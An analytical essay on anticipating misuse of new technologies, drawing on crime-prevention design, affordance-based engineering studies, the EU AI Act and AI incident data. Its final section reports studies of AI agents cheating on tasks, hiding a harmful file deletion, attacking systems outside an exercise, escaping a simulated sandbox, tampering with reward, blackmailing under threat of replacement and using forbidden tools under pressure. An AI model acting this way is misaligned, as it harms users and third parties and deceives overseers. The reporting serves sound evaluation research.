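Bicycle repair is a harmless example. A beginner and a professional mechanic each ask the same chatbot for advice, first on adjusting gears that slip and then on restoring a seized antique gear hub. In the testing model described earlier, with its steepness set to 1, the chance of success is $\sigma(\theta - b)$, where $\theta$ is ability and $b$ is difficulty. Let the beginner's ability be −3 and the mechanic's 3, and let the advice add 3 to either. The slipping gears have a difficulty of 0 and the antique hub a difficulty of 6. These invented numbers give the following chances:

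| Task | Beginner alone | Beginner with chatbot | Mechanic alone | Mechanic with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping gears | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Antique hub | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |

The chatbot adds 45 percentage points to the beginner's chances of fixing the slipping gears and fewer than five to the mechanic's. It adds 45 points to the mechanic's chances of fixing the antique hub and almost nothing to the beginner's. If 1,000 beginners and ten mechanics each tried both repairs once, the advice would produce about 450 extra gear repairs, nearly all by beginners, but only about seven extra hub repairs, most of them by mechanics.

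An analyst of misuse should therefore consider large numbers of newcomers when an offence is easy, and a few skilled people when it is hard. The example assumes that advice adds the same amount to everyone's ability, which may be false, since a beginner is less likely to notice the chatbot's mistakes. Access also matters, because neither person can use the advice without a spanner.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that, since the harmful aim comes from the user, safeguards have to address how people use a system, by controlling access and limiting assistance.

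### Thinking like a thief

For decades, criminologists have tried to foresee how new products will be misused. In *Future Imperfect*, an article from the winter of 2001–02, Paul Ekblom advised designers to "think thief", meaning to look for opportunities as an offender would. In one of his examples, a borough introduces wheelie bins and burglaries rise within weeks, because burglars climb on the bins to get over garden walls and then hide stolen goods in them.

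Ekblom borrows the criminologist Ken Pease's term "crime harvest" for the wave of crime that follows when designers ignore such possibilities, as they did with early mobile phones. In Ekblom's view, reacting after a harvest is the worst option, watching for new tricks and warning others is better, and anticipating the tricks is best. Statistical forecasts are of limited use for this. They can extend a trend and predict more property crime in general, but they miss the new methods that ingenious people invent. Ekblom therefore wants analysts to reason from the causes of crime.

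Ekblom (2008), in *Designing Products Against Crime*, combined two frameworks for this purpose. The "Conjunction of Criminal Opportunity" sets out the immediate causes that must come together for a crime to occur, under 11 headings covering the offender and the situation. "Misdeeds and Security" identifies the broad kinds of crime risk a product may face. In the earlier article, Ekblom wrote that offenders misappropriate, mistreat or misuse new products and misbehave in new environments. With an AI system, a thief might copy the model (misappropriation), an attacker might plant instructions in the text it reads (mistreatment), a fraudster might have it write scam messages (misuse), and users might harass one another on a service built around it (misbehaviour). An analyst who treats the system only as a tool for offenders would overlook the first two, in which it is the target.

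The framework of causes can be turned into questions to ask about any new product. The table applies some of them to a hypothetical app that clones the voices of people who are losing their speech.

| Question adapted from Ekblom | Possible answer for the voice app |
|---|---|
| Does it give offenders tools, knowledge or skills? | A fraudster with a short recording can imitate a stranger's relative |
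| Does it make the risk and effort seem low? | The fraudster never has to meet the victim |
| Does it make a target more vulnerable? | Banks that recognise customers by voice become easier to deceive |
| Does it help offenders remove traces? | The app deletes recordings after a day |
| Does it weaken people who might prevent the crime? | A clerk who knows a customer's voice can no longer rely on it |

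Only the first and fourth answers concern what the app does. The others come from looking at banks, clerks and victims, which a list of the app's functions would not include.

Offenders also adapt, so Ekblom describes prevention as an arms race in which knowledge of what works keeps losing its value. Public buildings once protected their fittings with oddly shaped bolts that ordinary spanners could not grip. Then mail-order catalogues began to advertise a universal socket spanner, and the strategy failed. A capable AI model could do the same to defences that depend on effort. If a council receives few bogus complaints because each takes an hour to write, a chatbot removes that protection. To find such cases, an analyst has to ask what has stopped people from causing a particular harm so far, and whether the model changes that.

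Ekblom warns against false alarms as well as surprises. His questions help analysts find possibilities they might otherwise miss, but analysts cannot use the questions alone to decide which answers deserve money and attention.

### Evidence from products designed against crime

*What Do You Mean, 'Is It Secure?'* (Ekblom and Sidebottom, 2007) describes a European project called MARC, which tried to rate the theft risk of consumer electronics by comparing each product's vulnerability to theft with its security. A device whose high value attracts thieves should have correspondingly strong protection, such as an access code. Products that were both vulnerable and insecure would be the first candidates for government action, preferably while designers could still change them.

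Ekblom and Sidebottom attribute the project's serious difficulties partly to inadequate concepts and terminology. Assessors who understand "secure" differently cannot be expected to give the same rating. Analysts of AI systems face a similar problem with "affordance", which some use to mean a tool and others a possible action.

Other obstacles arose with a simpler product, a clip that fastens a customer's bag to a table in a bar. According to *Grippa Clip*, a project description from the University of the Arts London, design problems and criminals' techniques limited the use of an earlier version, the Chelsea Clip, so a team developed a new one. Ekblom, Bowers and colleagues (2012) explain in *Reducing bag theft in bars* that the idea looks very simple, but designing the clip meant resolving many complex requirements.

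The team then planned a proper trial. Ekblom reports in the introduction to the 2012 book *Design Against Crime* that the team had about 2,000 clips made, chose 14 test bars and 13 control bars, and carried out observations. But the 2008 financial crisis hit the company that owned the bars, which then withdrew. A later version reached a trial with a café retailer in 2010 and 2011, and the project team reported very positive results.

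The control bars would have shown whether thefts were falling anyway, but the larger trial might still have been inconclusive if thefts were rare. With an average of two thefts per bar, there would be 26 in the 13 control bars. A clip that prevented 30% of thefts would leave about 20 in the 14 test bars, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Serious misuse of any one AI product may be rarer still, so it could be very hard for a developer to prove that a safeguard had prevented anything.

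Ekblom considers motor vehicles arguably the only products that regulation has so far succeeded in making resistant to crime. British insurers run a laboratory where testers try to break into new car models. This "attack testing" combines the two methods compared here, because testers must think of what a thief could do and then find out whether it works. Ekblom also argues that manufacturers lack incentives to prevent crimes whose costs fall on other people.

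### What affordances leave unexplained

Criminologists who study digital technology have recently taken up the concept of affordance. In their chapter *Affordances*, Wood and Arpke-Wales (2025) find the concept useful for explaining how a technology's features create opportunities for harm without treating the technology as the sole cause. For example, researchers have examined how people used Twitter's targeted advertising to abuse transgender people.

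Wood and Arpke-Wales recommend a distinction that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew between "affordance facts", which are what an object enables someone to do, and "affordance solicitations", which are the ways it invites an action. A screwdriver normally invites someone to turn a screw. During a violent fight, someone may see its sharp tip as a weapon, although its designers didn't intend that use. Every screwdriver makes stabbing possible, so that fact alone predicts almost nothing. An analyst has to describe the situation as well as the tool to judge when a harmful use is likely.

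Affordances cannot explain every harm that involves technology. Technologies can contribute to harm without anyone using them. Lead from old pipes and paint may affect children's brains in ways that make violence more likely later, but this effect does not depend on what the pipes and paint allow people to do. Other harms result from the combined actions of many people, such as when a post spreads widely without anyone planning it. Knowing that each user can share the post does not explain how far it spreads.

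Their broadest complaint is that the concept focuses on what people can do with technology and neglects its effects on them. Suppose a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening and gradually becomes more hostile to his neighbours. A list of actions the chatbot makes possible for him would omit the change in his aims. This is a serious gap for a misuse analysis, which usually takes the harmful aim as given.

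The same caution applies to safeguards. A personal safety app may let someone share their location with friends, yet have no effect on their chance of becoming a victim. Wood and Arpke-Wales therefore separate a protective technology's affordances from its impact, which researchers have to measure.

### Failures of imagination

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked researchers to submit statements on the possible harms of their work, including "potential nefarious uses". In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) examined 35 of the accepted papers. Some researchers blamed possible harm on malicious users or careless engineers while ignoring what their own methods made technically possible. Others suggested that theoretical work needed no such reflection, or used the statement to promote their work.

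Boyarskaya and colleagues suspect that people often fail to anticipate harm because of "failures of imagination", a phrase from Arthur C. Clarke. They ask researchers to consider who a system might affect (including people who never use it), what it affords them, and in what circumstances harm could follow. This was an early call to include affordances in predictions of harm from AI. In one of their examples, developers built software to judge the mood of product reviews, and others later used it to predict suicidal intent.

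Boyarskaya and colleagues are sceptical of checklists, which tend to be general and may narrow the range of harms that people consider. That is a problem for the risk registers described earlier, though a team with no checklist may consider even fewer harms. They did not test whether their questions led anyone to predict more harms, and they list themes in the statements without counting them. They also quote David Collingridge's "dilemma of control", which is that nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and change has become expensive by the time the need is apparent.

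### Reasonably foreseeable misuse in EU law

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this foresight. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

The duty falls mainly on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 will require them to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to take measures against those risks. When choosing the measures, they must consider what technical knowledge and training they can expect the organisations using the system to have. Article 13 will require them to warn those organisations about foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety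 or fundamental rights.

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. An employer might use its scores to decide which existing workers to dismiss, and the company could easily have foreseen that. A burglar who obtained the records might use them to work out who will be away from home on night shifts. It is less clear whether the company should have foreseen this. The definition covers deliberate wrongdoing as well as carelessness, but it sets no minimum probability for a misuse to count as foreseeable.

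The provider therefore has to separate likely misuse from remote misuse, not just list everything that is possible. This is the discrimination test set out at the start. Describing the intended purpose narrowly doesn't remove the duty, because any use outside that purpose becomes misuse and may still be foreseeable. A published warning or an earlier incident would presumably make it harder to argue that a later incident was unforeseeable.

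### How often misuse appears among AI incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* uses the Act's distinction between intended use and misuse to code incidents, but leaves out foreseeability because that is a legal question. Its main results instead concern types of risk. Of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, 43% were classed as malicious actors and misuse, and 13% as safety failures and limitations of the AI system itself. Among the 1,901 incidents that the researchers matched to company filings, the figures were 8% and 30%.

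The smaller, matched set is a poor guide to how common misuse is. It could include an incident only if a company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission had provided or deployed the system. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents in the misuse category, the records list no provider or deployer. About 4% of misuse incidents entered the matched set, compared with about a third of other incidents. The 43% figure is more informative, though it too depends on what journalists chose to report.

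The other 57% should also not be treated as harm from intended use, because misuse can occur without malice, as when an employer dismisses workers on the basis of a tool meant for ranking applicants. A government that buys a face-recognition system for mass surveillance and uses it for that purpose belongs in the malicious category, even though the use is intended. An analyst who looked only for departures from the intended purpose would miss such a case.

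The study also gives evidence about whether companies foresaw the incidents, because their filings are dated and must describe the risks that matter to investors. In 45% of the 1,901 incidents, a company involved had already disclosed the relevant type of risk. However, the criteria for a match were generous. Two AI models checked a sample of 94 incidents disclosed both before and after the event, and one model classified 43 of the incidents as matching only a general warning. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a disclosure of its chatbot's later false answers. A warning that general covers almost any failure, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first.

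In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the event. For fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, the share was 42%. Most of these cases involved a user or third party misusing the system, for instance to run scam advertisements with faked videos on Facebook. The researchers point out that the harm falls on the victims and rarely reaches the company. Companies may therefore leave out a risk more because investors don't bear its cost than because they failed to imagine it, which is close to Ekblom's complaint about manufacturers.

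### Whether publishing the analysis helps offenders

A good analysis of how something could be misused also gives ideas to people who want to misuse it. In one of Ekblom's examples, a maths student cracks a satellite television company's security code and spreads the method on the internet, and the company starts losing a lot of revenue.

One reply is that offenders already know most of what an analyst would publish, or could get it by asking a chatbot. This is an empirical claim about the baseline in the formula for assisted capability, and it will be true of only some entries. Most fraudsters already know that a cloned voice can deceive a relative, but a tested list of hidden affordances, ranked by how well they work, would save an offender a lot of trial and error.

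Analysts can also leave out the procedures for causing harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls itself "deliberately non-operational" because it identifies the conditions for catastrophe and questions for defenders without explaining how to cause a catastrophe. A bank that reads "fraudsters may imitate customers' voices" knows enough to start calling customers back on a registered number. This approach fails when knowing a fact is enough to exploit it, as with the rubber pipes that Norman saw across a park road, which anyone could drive through after learning that they bend.

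In such cases, analysts can first tell the people who can fix the problem, and publish later. How much this helps depends on the share of attempts the fix blocks. If publication leads ten times as many people to know a method, and they are as inclined to use it as those who already knew, attempts rise tenfold. A fix that blocks 95% of attempts would then halve the harm, since $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, but one that blocks 80% would double it.

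Ekblom favours sharing crime-prevention knowledge widely among designers, because crime problems vary too much from place to place for a small group of experts to handle them all. But he says the sharing should stop short of empowering criminals. Less can be shared safely about AI models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot fix copies that other people already have.

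## What design studies show about predicting unintended use

Engineers have used affordances to look for unwanted uses of physical products since 2001, when Jonathan Maier and Georges Fadel of Clemson University proposed a design method based on the concept. Later studies give some evidence that such methods make products easier to use, but very little that they help designers predict harmful uses.

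### Positive and negative affordances

Engineers usually begin with a product's functions, meaning what it is supposed to do. A drill's function is to make holes. Pols, who compared three approaches to design in 2015, reports that critics find this starting point too narrow because functions alone don't cover matters such as cost and maintenance.

In *Identifying Affordances*, Maier and Fadel (2007) begin with what a product should and should not let people do. They call an affordance positive if it benefits the user and negative if it harms the user. The designer tries to create positive affordances and remove or weaken negative ones. The paper describes four ways of identifying both kinds.

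The first is to decide on them before any design exists. The team works out who will use the product, interviews those people about what they want and don't want it to do, and ranks the answers. The team also uses a standard template to check for common entries, such as maintenance, disposal and injury.

Designers can also experiment directly by having people try a prototype. Maier and Fadel recommend including everyone who will handle the product, such as service technicians and factory workers, because they may notice affordances that the designers miss.

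Designers without a prototype can imagine the object and ask what affordances it would have. Maier and Fadel accept that this only works for affordances similar to those the designer has encountered before. Designers also tend to fixate on the first reasonable idea they have.

The fourth way is to have a computer compare the shape of a new product with a database of shapes whose affordances engineers already know, such as sharp edges that cut. In 2007 this system was still in development, and it could not have recognised any affordance missing from its database.

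Of the four methods, direct experimentation seems the most likely to reveal a use nobody has thought of. It works less well for deliberate harm, because people who intend harm are unlikely to volunteer for a product test.

Maier and Fadel note that a chair or a drill can break a window, but they consider this use too general to interest most designers. They do expect designers to foresee that someone might stand on the chair and fall, or use the drill in the wet and get a shock. This priority makes sense for a manufacturer worried about injured customers. But they judge benefit and harm from the user's point of view, so a voice-cloning app that helps a fraudster would have a positive affordance for the fraudster. An analyst of misuse also has to consider the victims.

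### A matrix for an office chair

To connect affordances with the parts of a product, Maier, Sandel and Fadel (2008), in *Extending the Affordance Structure Matrix*, use a table with a column for each part and a row for each affordance. The designer enters a plus where a part helps, a minus where it does harm and nothing where it has no bearing. In the row for an unwanted affordance, a minus means that the part makes the problem worse. A row or column with $h$ pluses and $d$ minuses gets the score

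$$100 \times \frac{h - d}{h + d}$$

which runs from −100 to 100. In their example, a vacuum cleaner, the belt scored −33, as a part with one plus and two minuses would. The rows for noise and for blowing dirt in front of the machine were also negative, and the real machine had both faults. Across the whole product, 70% of the marks were pluses.

The table below applies the method to an invented office chair. The unwanted use is standing on it to reach a shelf.

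| Affordance | Seat | Backrest | Castors | Swivelling lift | Armrests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting (wanted) | + | + | | + | + | 100 |
| Rolling along a desk (wanted) | | | + | | − | 0 |
| Standing on it (unwanted) | − | + | − | − | | −50 |
| Score | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The seat gets a minus in the last row because it looks like a step. The castors and the lift get minuses because the castors roll and the lift swivels, which makes a fall more likely. The backrest gives the person something to hold. The three minuses show the designer which parts to change. Castors that lock under a person's weight would make standing safer, but they would also stop a seated person from rolling along the desk. The full matrix has one extra section for recording such conflicts between affordances and another for connections between parts.

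The designer had to know that people stand on chairs before adding the row for it. That row lowers the share of favourable marks from 83% (five pluses and one minus) to 60% (six pluses and four minuses), so a designer who didn't think of standing would give the same chair a better score. Every mark also has the same weight, so a broken hip counts no more than an armrest that bumps into the desk.

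Maier and colleagues call the percentages a rough indication and use them to direct the designer's attention, which seems reasonable. But their vacuum cleaner was an existing product whose noise anyone could hear by switching it on. So the example shows how to trace a known fault to particular parts, which is easier than predicting an unknown one.

### Redesigns that made products easier to use

The clearest experiment is in *An Affordance-Based Methodology for Package Design* (de la Fuente, Gustafson and colleagues, 2014), which studied the packaging of an emergency drug for severe allergic reactions. The cardboard box held a syringe and a vial, and anyone who opened it at the wrong end found cardboard dividers in the way. The researchers chose it largely because of anecdotes that it was difficult to use.

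The researchers watched people use the box, broke the task into actions such as finding, gripping and tearing, and worked out which features prompted each action. The direction of the printed text made the wrong end look like the top, and the glued flap at that end looked as if it was meant to be opened, which made it a false affordance. They turned the text round, added a tab to the correct end and made the edges at the other end less visible.

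They then asked 26 people, 17 of whom had links to healthcare, to empty both versions as fast as they could. Practice could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers varied which version came first. The average time fell from 15.08 seconds with the old box to 7.73 with the new one. Nineteen people started at the wrong end of the old box, and nobody did with the new one. If the two designs had been equally confusing, the chance of all 19 differences favouring the same design would have been $2 \times 0.5^{19}$, or about one in 260,000.

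The improvement was therefore almost certainly real, though it may be smaller in an ambulance. Every box in the test lay with its text the right way up, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have encouraged people to open the top of both versions. They also didn't compare their method with another one. A designer who had only heard that people open the wrong end might have made the same changes without knowing the word "affordance". Because the researchers found the fault by watching people make the mistake, the experiment provides evidence about usability but little about prediction.

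Other researchers have given designers a repository of product features sorted by the actions they make possible. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2013), in *User Activity Analysis for Design for Affordance*, tried this with a steam iron that has a water tank and a stand. They filmed five people using it for the first time and identified 109 points where an activity involved a particular feature. Each point received scores from 0 to 2 for how easily people perceived the feature, judged what to do and did it. Any average below 2 counted as a problem, so one imperfect score was enough to flag one.

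By this strict standard, 31 of the 109 points had problems, involving half of the iron's 36 features. One of these features was the bar of the stand, which users did not realise they could hold. A practising designer looked up "hand grasp-ability" in the repository and added a handle with a hollowed surface. Kim and colleagues do not report testing the handle with users, so the study shows that a designer can get ideas from the repository but not that the ideas work. They also admit that the procedure can be laborious.

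In 2015, the journal *AI EDAM* published a special issue on affordances that included a paper by Kim on repositories. *Affordances in design*, the editorial by Brown and Maier, describes Kim's case studies of a drink tumbler and a handcart, which involved both novice and experienced designers. The repository helped them reuse features that earlier designers had chosen to make an action possible. A similar collection of features that had led to harm could help designers avoid repeating old mistakes, but it would not cover new ones.

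### Studies of unintended uses

Designers can anticipate some of the uses they don't intend. Nelson, Buisine and Aoussat (2009), in *Assisting Designers in the Anticipation of Future Product Use*, separate these from uses that take designers by surprise. (They call deliberate departures from the intended use "misappropriation" and keep "misuse" for unintentional ones, so a fraudster's use of a chatbot would be misappropriation in their terms.)

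Nelson and colleagues doubt that designers can foresee every use of a product. People adapt products to situations the designers never considered, and a design team can discuss only so many scenarios. For example, agricultural advisers took a trap meant for catching parasites on single plants and used it to decide when to treat whole fields.

The most encouraging case of prediction comes from a chemical plant. The researcher Béguin ran simulations with the plant's operators while designers developed a new control interface. The simulations showed that the operators used a heat alarm as a thermometer. The designers wanted to stop this, so they fitted a separate heat sensor.

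Here a team identified an unwanted use early enough to change the design. But this is one success, and Béguin achieved it by involving the people who would use the equipment, without a list of affordances. The operators also had a legitimate reason to want to know the temperature, whereas someone planning a crime would be less likely to reveal their intended use in a simulation.

Hassan, Zainal Abidin and colleagues (2024), in *Photo-Based Research*, studied a use that people had already discovered. They showed 30 product designers a social media photograph of parents bathing a baby in a wash basin, and asked how far they agreed with four explanations. The designers agreed most often (93%) that the basin was suitable for the job. In an earlier survey, users had agreed most often that such behaviour was a quick solution (89%), and 84% had agreed that the object's suitability explained it.

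Hassan and colleagues suggest that designers should consider such differences early. But the evidence for a difference is weak, because the nine-point gap on suitability amounts to fewer than three of the 30 designers. People also tend to agree with plausible explanations that a researcher offers them. To study prediction, the researchers could have shown designers an empty basin, asked them to list its likely uses and counted how many mentioned babies.

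Koutamanis, an architecture researcher at Delft University of Technology, has a theory that designers intuitively perceive which affordances a design would probably offer users, because they have used similar things themselves and watched other people do so. Most people share this ability, but designers need some training, or at least familiarity with design, to perceive what they can do with drawings and other representations of a building.

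Koutamanis based the theory on a review of earlier work and did not test designers. If he is right, intuition should work best for users who resemble the designer. He mentions a gap between what architects perceive and what users of their buildings perceive. In one study he cites, children made unofficial paths across a schoolyard, sometimes to escape supervision. An adult designer may never have had that aim, or may have forgotten it. A designer would find it even harder to imagine what a skilled fraudster wants.

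### Comparing predictions with later events

Maier, Sandel and Fadel (2009), in *Experiments Comparing Function Structures to Affordance Structures*, took apart four consumer products and diagrammed each one twice, once by its functions, which is the traditional approach, and once by its affordances. They then compared the number and types of items in the diagrams. This can show how the two descriptions differ, but a diagram with more items isn't necessarily better for predicting what people will do.

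A proper test would need two teams and some patience. Suppose one team uses affordances and the other uses conventional failure analysis, and each lists the unintended uses it expects of a new chair. Researchers lock the lists away, sell the chair and spend a year recording what buyers do with it. They might get these invented results:

| | Affordance team | Failure-analysis team |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in advance | 60 | 20 |
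| Listed uses that occurred, out of 12 observed | 9 | 6 |
| Share of observed uses predicted | 75% | 50% |
| Share of predictions that came true | 15% | 30% |

In this case the affordance team would do better on coverage and worse on discrimination, two of the four tests set out at the start. Because the lists predate the sale, the results would also measure foresight. To learn about harm, the researchers would have to score harmful uses separately, and these might be so rare that the study would need many products.

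None of the design studies described above did anything like this. Some research on human error comes closer, because it compares predicted mistakes with observed ones. But pressing the wrong button by accident is different from looking for a way to hurt somebody, and a method that predicts accidents might not predict deliberate misuse.

### Objections from design researchers

The most common complaint about affordance is that the concept is vague. Harwood and Hafezieh (2017), in *‘Affordance’*, found that researchers use the word with divergent meanings, and Brown and Maier concede the point in their editorial. But Hu (2012), in *Qualified Affordance-based Design*, a master's thesis supervised by Fadel, points out that "function" has no consistent scientific definition either, and engineers have used it productively for decades.

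A more serious objection is that any object has far too many affordances to list. In 2005 David Brown and Lucienne Blessing argued that starting from a function narrows the search, because the designer reasons backwards from a goal. They thought affordances would be more useful for finding undesirable actions that people could take with an existing design. Maier and Fadel replied that designers can and should decide on the affordances first and use them to guide the design.

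This disagreement hardly matters for predicting harm, since Brown and Blessing recommend affordances for that purpose. The large number of possible affordances is still a problem. Maier and Fadel compare affordances to colours. There are infinitely many colours, but the concept is still useful because the designer chooses which ones to use. This comparison works for wanted affordances but not for unwanted ones, because a product's users decide what to try, and they may try something the designer never considered.

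Brown and Maier indirectly suggest a better way to narrow the search. They quote the psychologist William James, who remarked that paper is essentially a writing surface to someone who is writing but a fuel to someone who needs a fire. The features people notice depend on what they want. A team could therefore follow Ekblom's advice to "think thief" and start from a goal such as stealing a customer's savings. This keeps the backward reasoning that Brown and Blessing value, but applies it to an offender's goal. This search covers only the goals the team thinks of, and accidents need a separate search because nobody intends them.

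Critics can also object that designers apply the concept of affordance after the fact. In a caption in his thesis, Hu writes that the pin-bolt joints of a virtual reality treadmill "afford the unexpected folding of the links". The word "unexpected" suggests that the team hadn't predicted the folding, and calling it an affordance afterwards adds little unless it leads to a better design. Hu then analyses which joints to fix, and the packaging researchers also turned an observed fault into an improvement. The method can therefore be useful even when designers don't predict a problem.

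In a commentary on the 2015 special issue, Norman describes a use that the designers may never have considered. In many European hotel rooms, the electricity works only while the key card is in a slot by the door. Norman keeps the power on by putting a small comb in the slot. A careful designer might have guessed that guests would insert another card, but only a very long list of predicted uses would include a comb. A shorter list could still cover it with an entry such as "anything thin enough to fit". Grouping uses by their effect makes surprises less likely but gives less detail about how each use will happen.

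He also criticised a paper on pushchairs in the same issue for treating the components as independent, which leaves out the effects of combining them. The matrix includes a section for connections between pairs of parts, but the designer still has to notice which pairs matter and what they do together.

In *A Review of Affordances and Affordance-Based Design to Address Usability*, Masoudi, Fadel and colleagues (2019) argue that affordance-based design neglects two strengths of the affordance concept in psychology. The method has no formal criteria for making an action easy to perceive, and it relies on ordinary ergonomic guidelines instead of ratios between a product and its user's body, like the ones Warren measured for stairs. The review is partly self-criticism, since Fadel helped develop the method.

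Masoudi and colleagues illustrate the first gap with a vertical keyboard. Users found it more comfortable than a flat one, and it put less strain on some arm muscles, but its developers had not considered whether typists could still find the keys. They want designers to keep the affordance method and add the missing parts, and they leave the experiments to future work.

Additions to a design might make wanted actions easier without helping anyone predict harmful ones. A design that makes its uses obvious makes them obvious to everyone, including toddlers. The designer would want to make unwanted actions less obvious, but would still have to identify them first.

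### Whether the results apply to AI software

Norman's commentary gives a reason for caution in applying these methods to software. He wrote that the concept of affordance is weaker where there are no physical devices, and that signifiers, or cues, become more important. This is a fair point about screens, but it is less convincing for AI agents, because an agent with access to a bank account can send money whether or not anything on the screen shows that it can.

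The results should carry over best to the fixed parts of an AI product. A window in which a user approves an agent's action is much like the drug box, since people have to understand it quickly and can easily start in the wrong place. Developers could watch 26 people use it, find out which features mislead them and test a new version. They should expect better usability, though probably not the same halving of the time.

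A cardboard flap works the same way for as long as the manufacturer makes the box, so a careful study of it stays valid for years. But a company may replace its AI model several times a year while the screen looks the same. If it used a method as laborious as the one for the steam iron, it might still be analysing the film when the next model arrived.

The matrix works less well for products that take open-ended instructions. A chatbot's text box contributes to every use that people can describe in words. If the matrix listed 50 wanted uses and 50 unwanted ones, the text box's column would have 50 pluses and 50 minuses, for a score of zero. The designer couldn't use that score to decide where to start, and removing the text box would remove the product. Separate columns for the chatbot's tools would be more informative, but many harmful uses, such as writing a scam message, need no tool.

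Software has a clear advantage in that developers can observe how people use it. Nelson and colleagues suggest putting sensors in products to detect unusual use. Their example is a car that detects overloading, warns the driver what might break and prompts them to choose whether to continue. Afterwards, the driver can report why the car was overloaded, and designers can use the answer in the next model. An AI service could similarly ask users why they are requesting something outside its intended purpose. Careless users and people with unusual but harmless needs might give useful answers, whereas a fraudster would probably lie. Nelson and colleagues also warn that people may switch off a system that seems to watch them constantly.

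Frequent releases would also make the missing test easier to run. Before each release, a developer could write down which unintended uses it expects, seal the list and compare it with the logs a month later. It could repeat this several times a year with the same product, with one team basing its predictions on affordances and another on failure analysis. The logs would miss harm that happens outside the product, such as a scam message that a user copies into an email, so the developer would also need reports from victims and the police.

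## What model audits predict that affordance analysis does not, and the reverse

No developer appears to have published sealed predictions of this kind, so any comparison between affordance analysis and model audits has to be indirect. The most useful experiments change either the model or the setting and keep the other fixed. An inventory of a setting can't explain why several models behave differently in it, just as a single score for a model can't explain why its behaviour changes between settings.

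### Different models in one setting

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing the results of its safety tests in December 2026. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Twenty models attempted the same 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

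Faisal describes an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. An inventory of affordances would list "delete files from the shared cache" for all 20 models, and the company couldn't remove that action because deleting files is the task. The company could limit the agent to files that nobody is using, if someone thought of that in advance, but only the test shows which models are likely to need the limit.

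Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and the scores have wide margins of error. Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. The test therefore can't reliably rank the models near the top, though it clearly separates them from those at the bottom. A low cheating score is also weak evidence about other dangers. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs but were among the best at resisting prompt injection.

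A model's general ability isn't a good guide to its honesty either. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking exercises, and that the rate of cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI suspects that the details of training matter more. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A later version of Astra got Gray Swan's best score, but the tasks were different, so the contrast could reflect either an improvement in the model or a difference between the tests.

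Comparisons between companies' models can't show why the models differ, because almost everything about their training is different. An experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026 changed only one part of the training. Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own environments where cheating could earn the reward. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on that summer's incidents, in which another AI model made up the response to each command.

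The retrained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems inside and outside the company. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the same hacking simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. Since the scenarios and tools were the same, the extra training must explain the difference between the two versions, and nobody could have predicted it from an inventory of those tools.

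The experiment also suggests applying affordance analysis to training environments. A flawed environment makes it possible to earn the reward without doing the task. If models that practise such actions become more willing to do harm later, a list of what the training tasks make possible could give early warning of a bad propensity. Anthropic already does something similar. During a freeze of about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and faulty configurations. However, Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false alarms, which left those environments in training for longer.

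### One model in different settings

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email, which contained material for blackmail. They varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. Either condition alone led some models to blackmail an employee or leak secrets, but they almost never did so when neither was present.

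The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed far more often in the runs where it concluded that the situation was real. However, the researchers sorted these runs by the model's conclusion and didn't control what it believed, so the belief may not have caused the difference. The study is now mainly of historical interest. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), states that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

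*PropensityBench* varied the pressure on an agent. In each scenario, the researchers gave the agent a safe tool and a forbidden one, told it that both would complete the task, and explained what harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages that increased the pressure in steps, for example by shortening the deadline or threatening to replace the agent. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2.2% of scenarios before any pressure, and had used it in 10.5% by the end. The average for all models by the end was 46.9%.

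Pressure may not explain all of this rise, because an agent that continued to the end had more chances to use the tool. There were 13 levels of pressure, including none, with up to 12 turns at each. If o3 had an independent 2.2% chance of using the tool at each level, it would have done so in about 25% of scenarios ($1 - 0.978^{13} \approx 0.25$) even if pressure had no effect. The observed figure was lower, presumably because an agent that has resisted once in a scenario tends to resist again. A cleaner test would give a second group of agents the same number of turns without the pressure messages.

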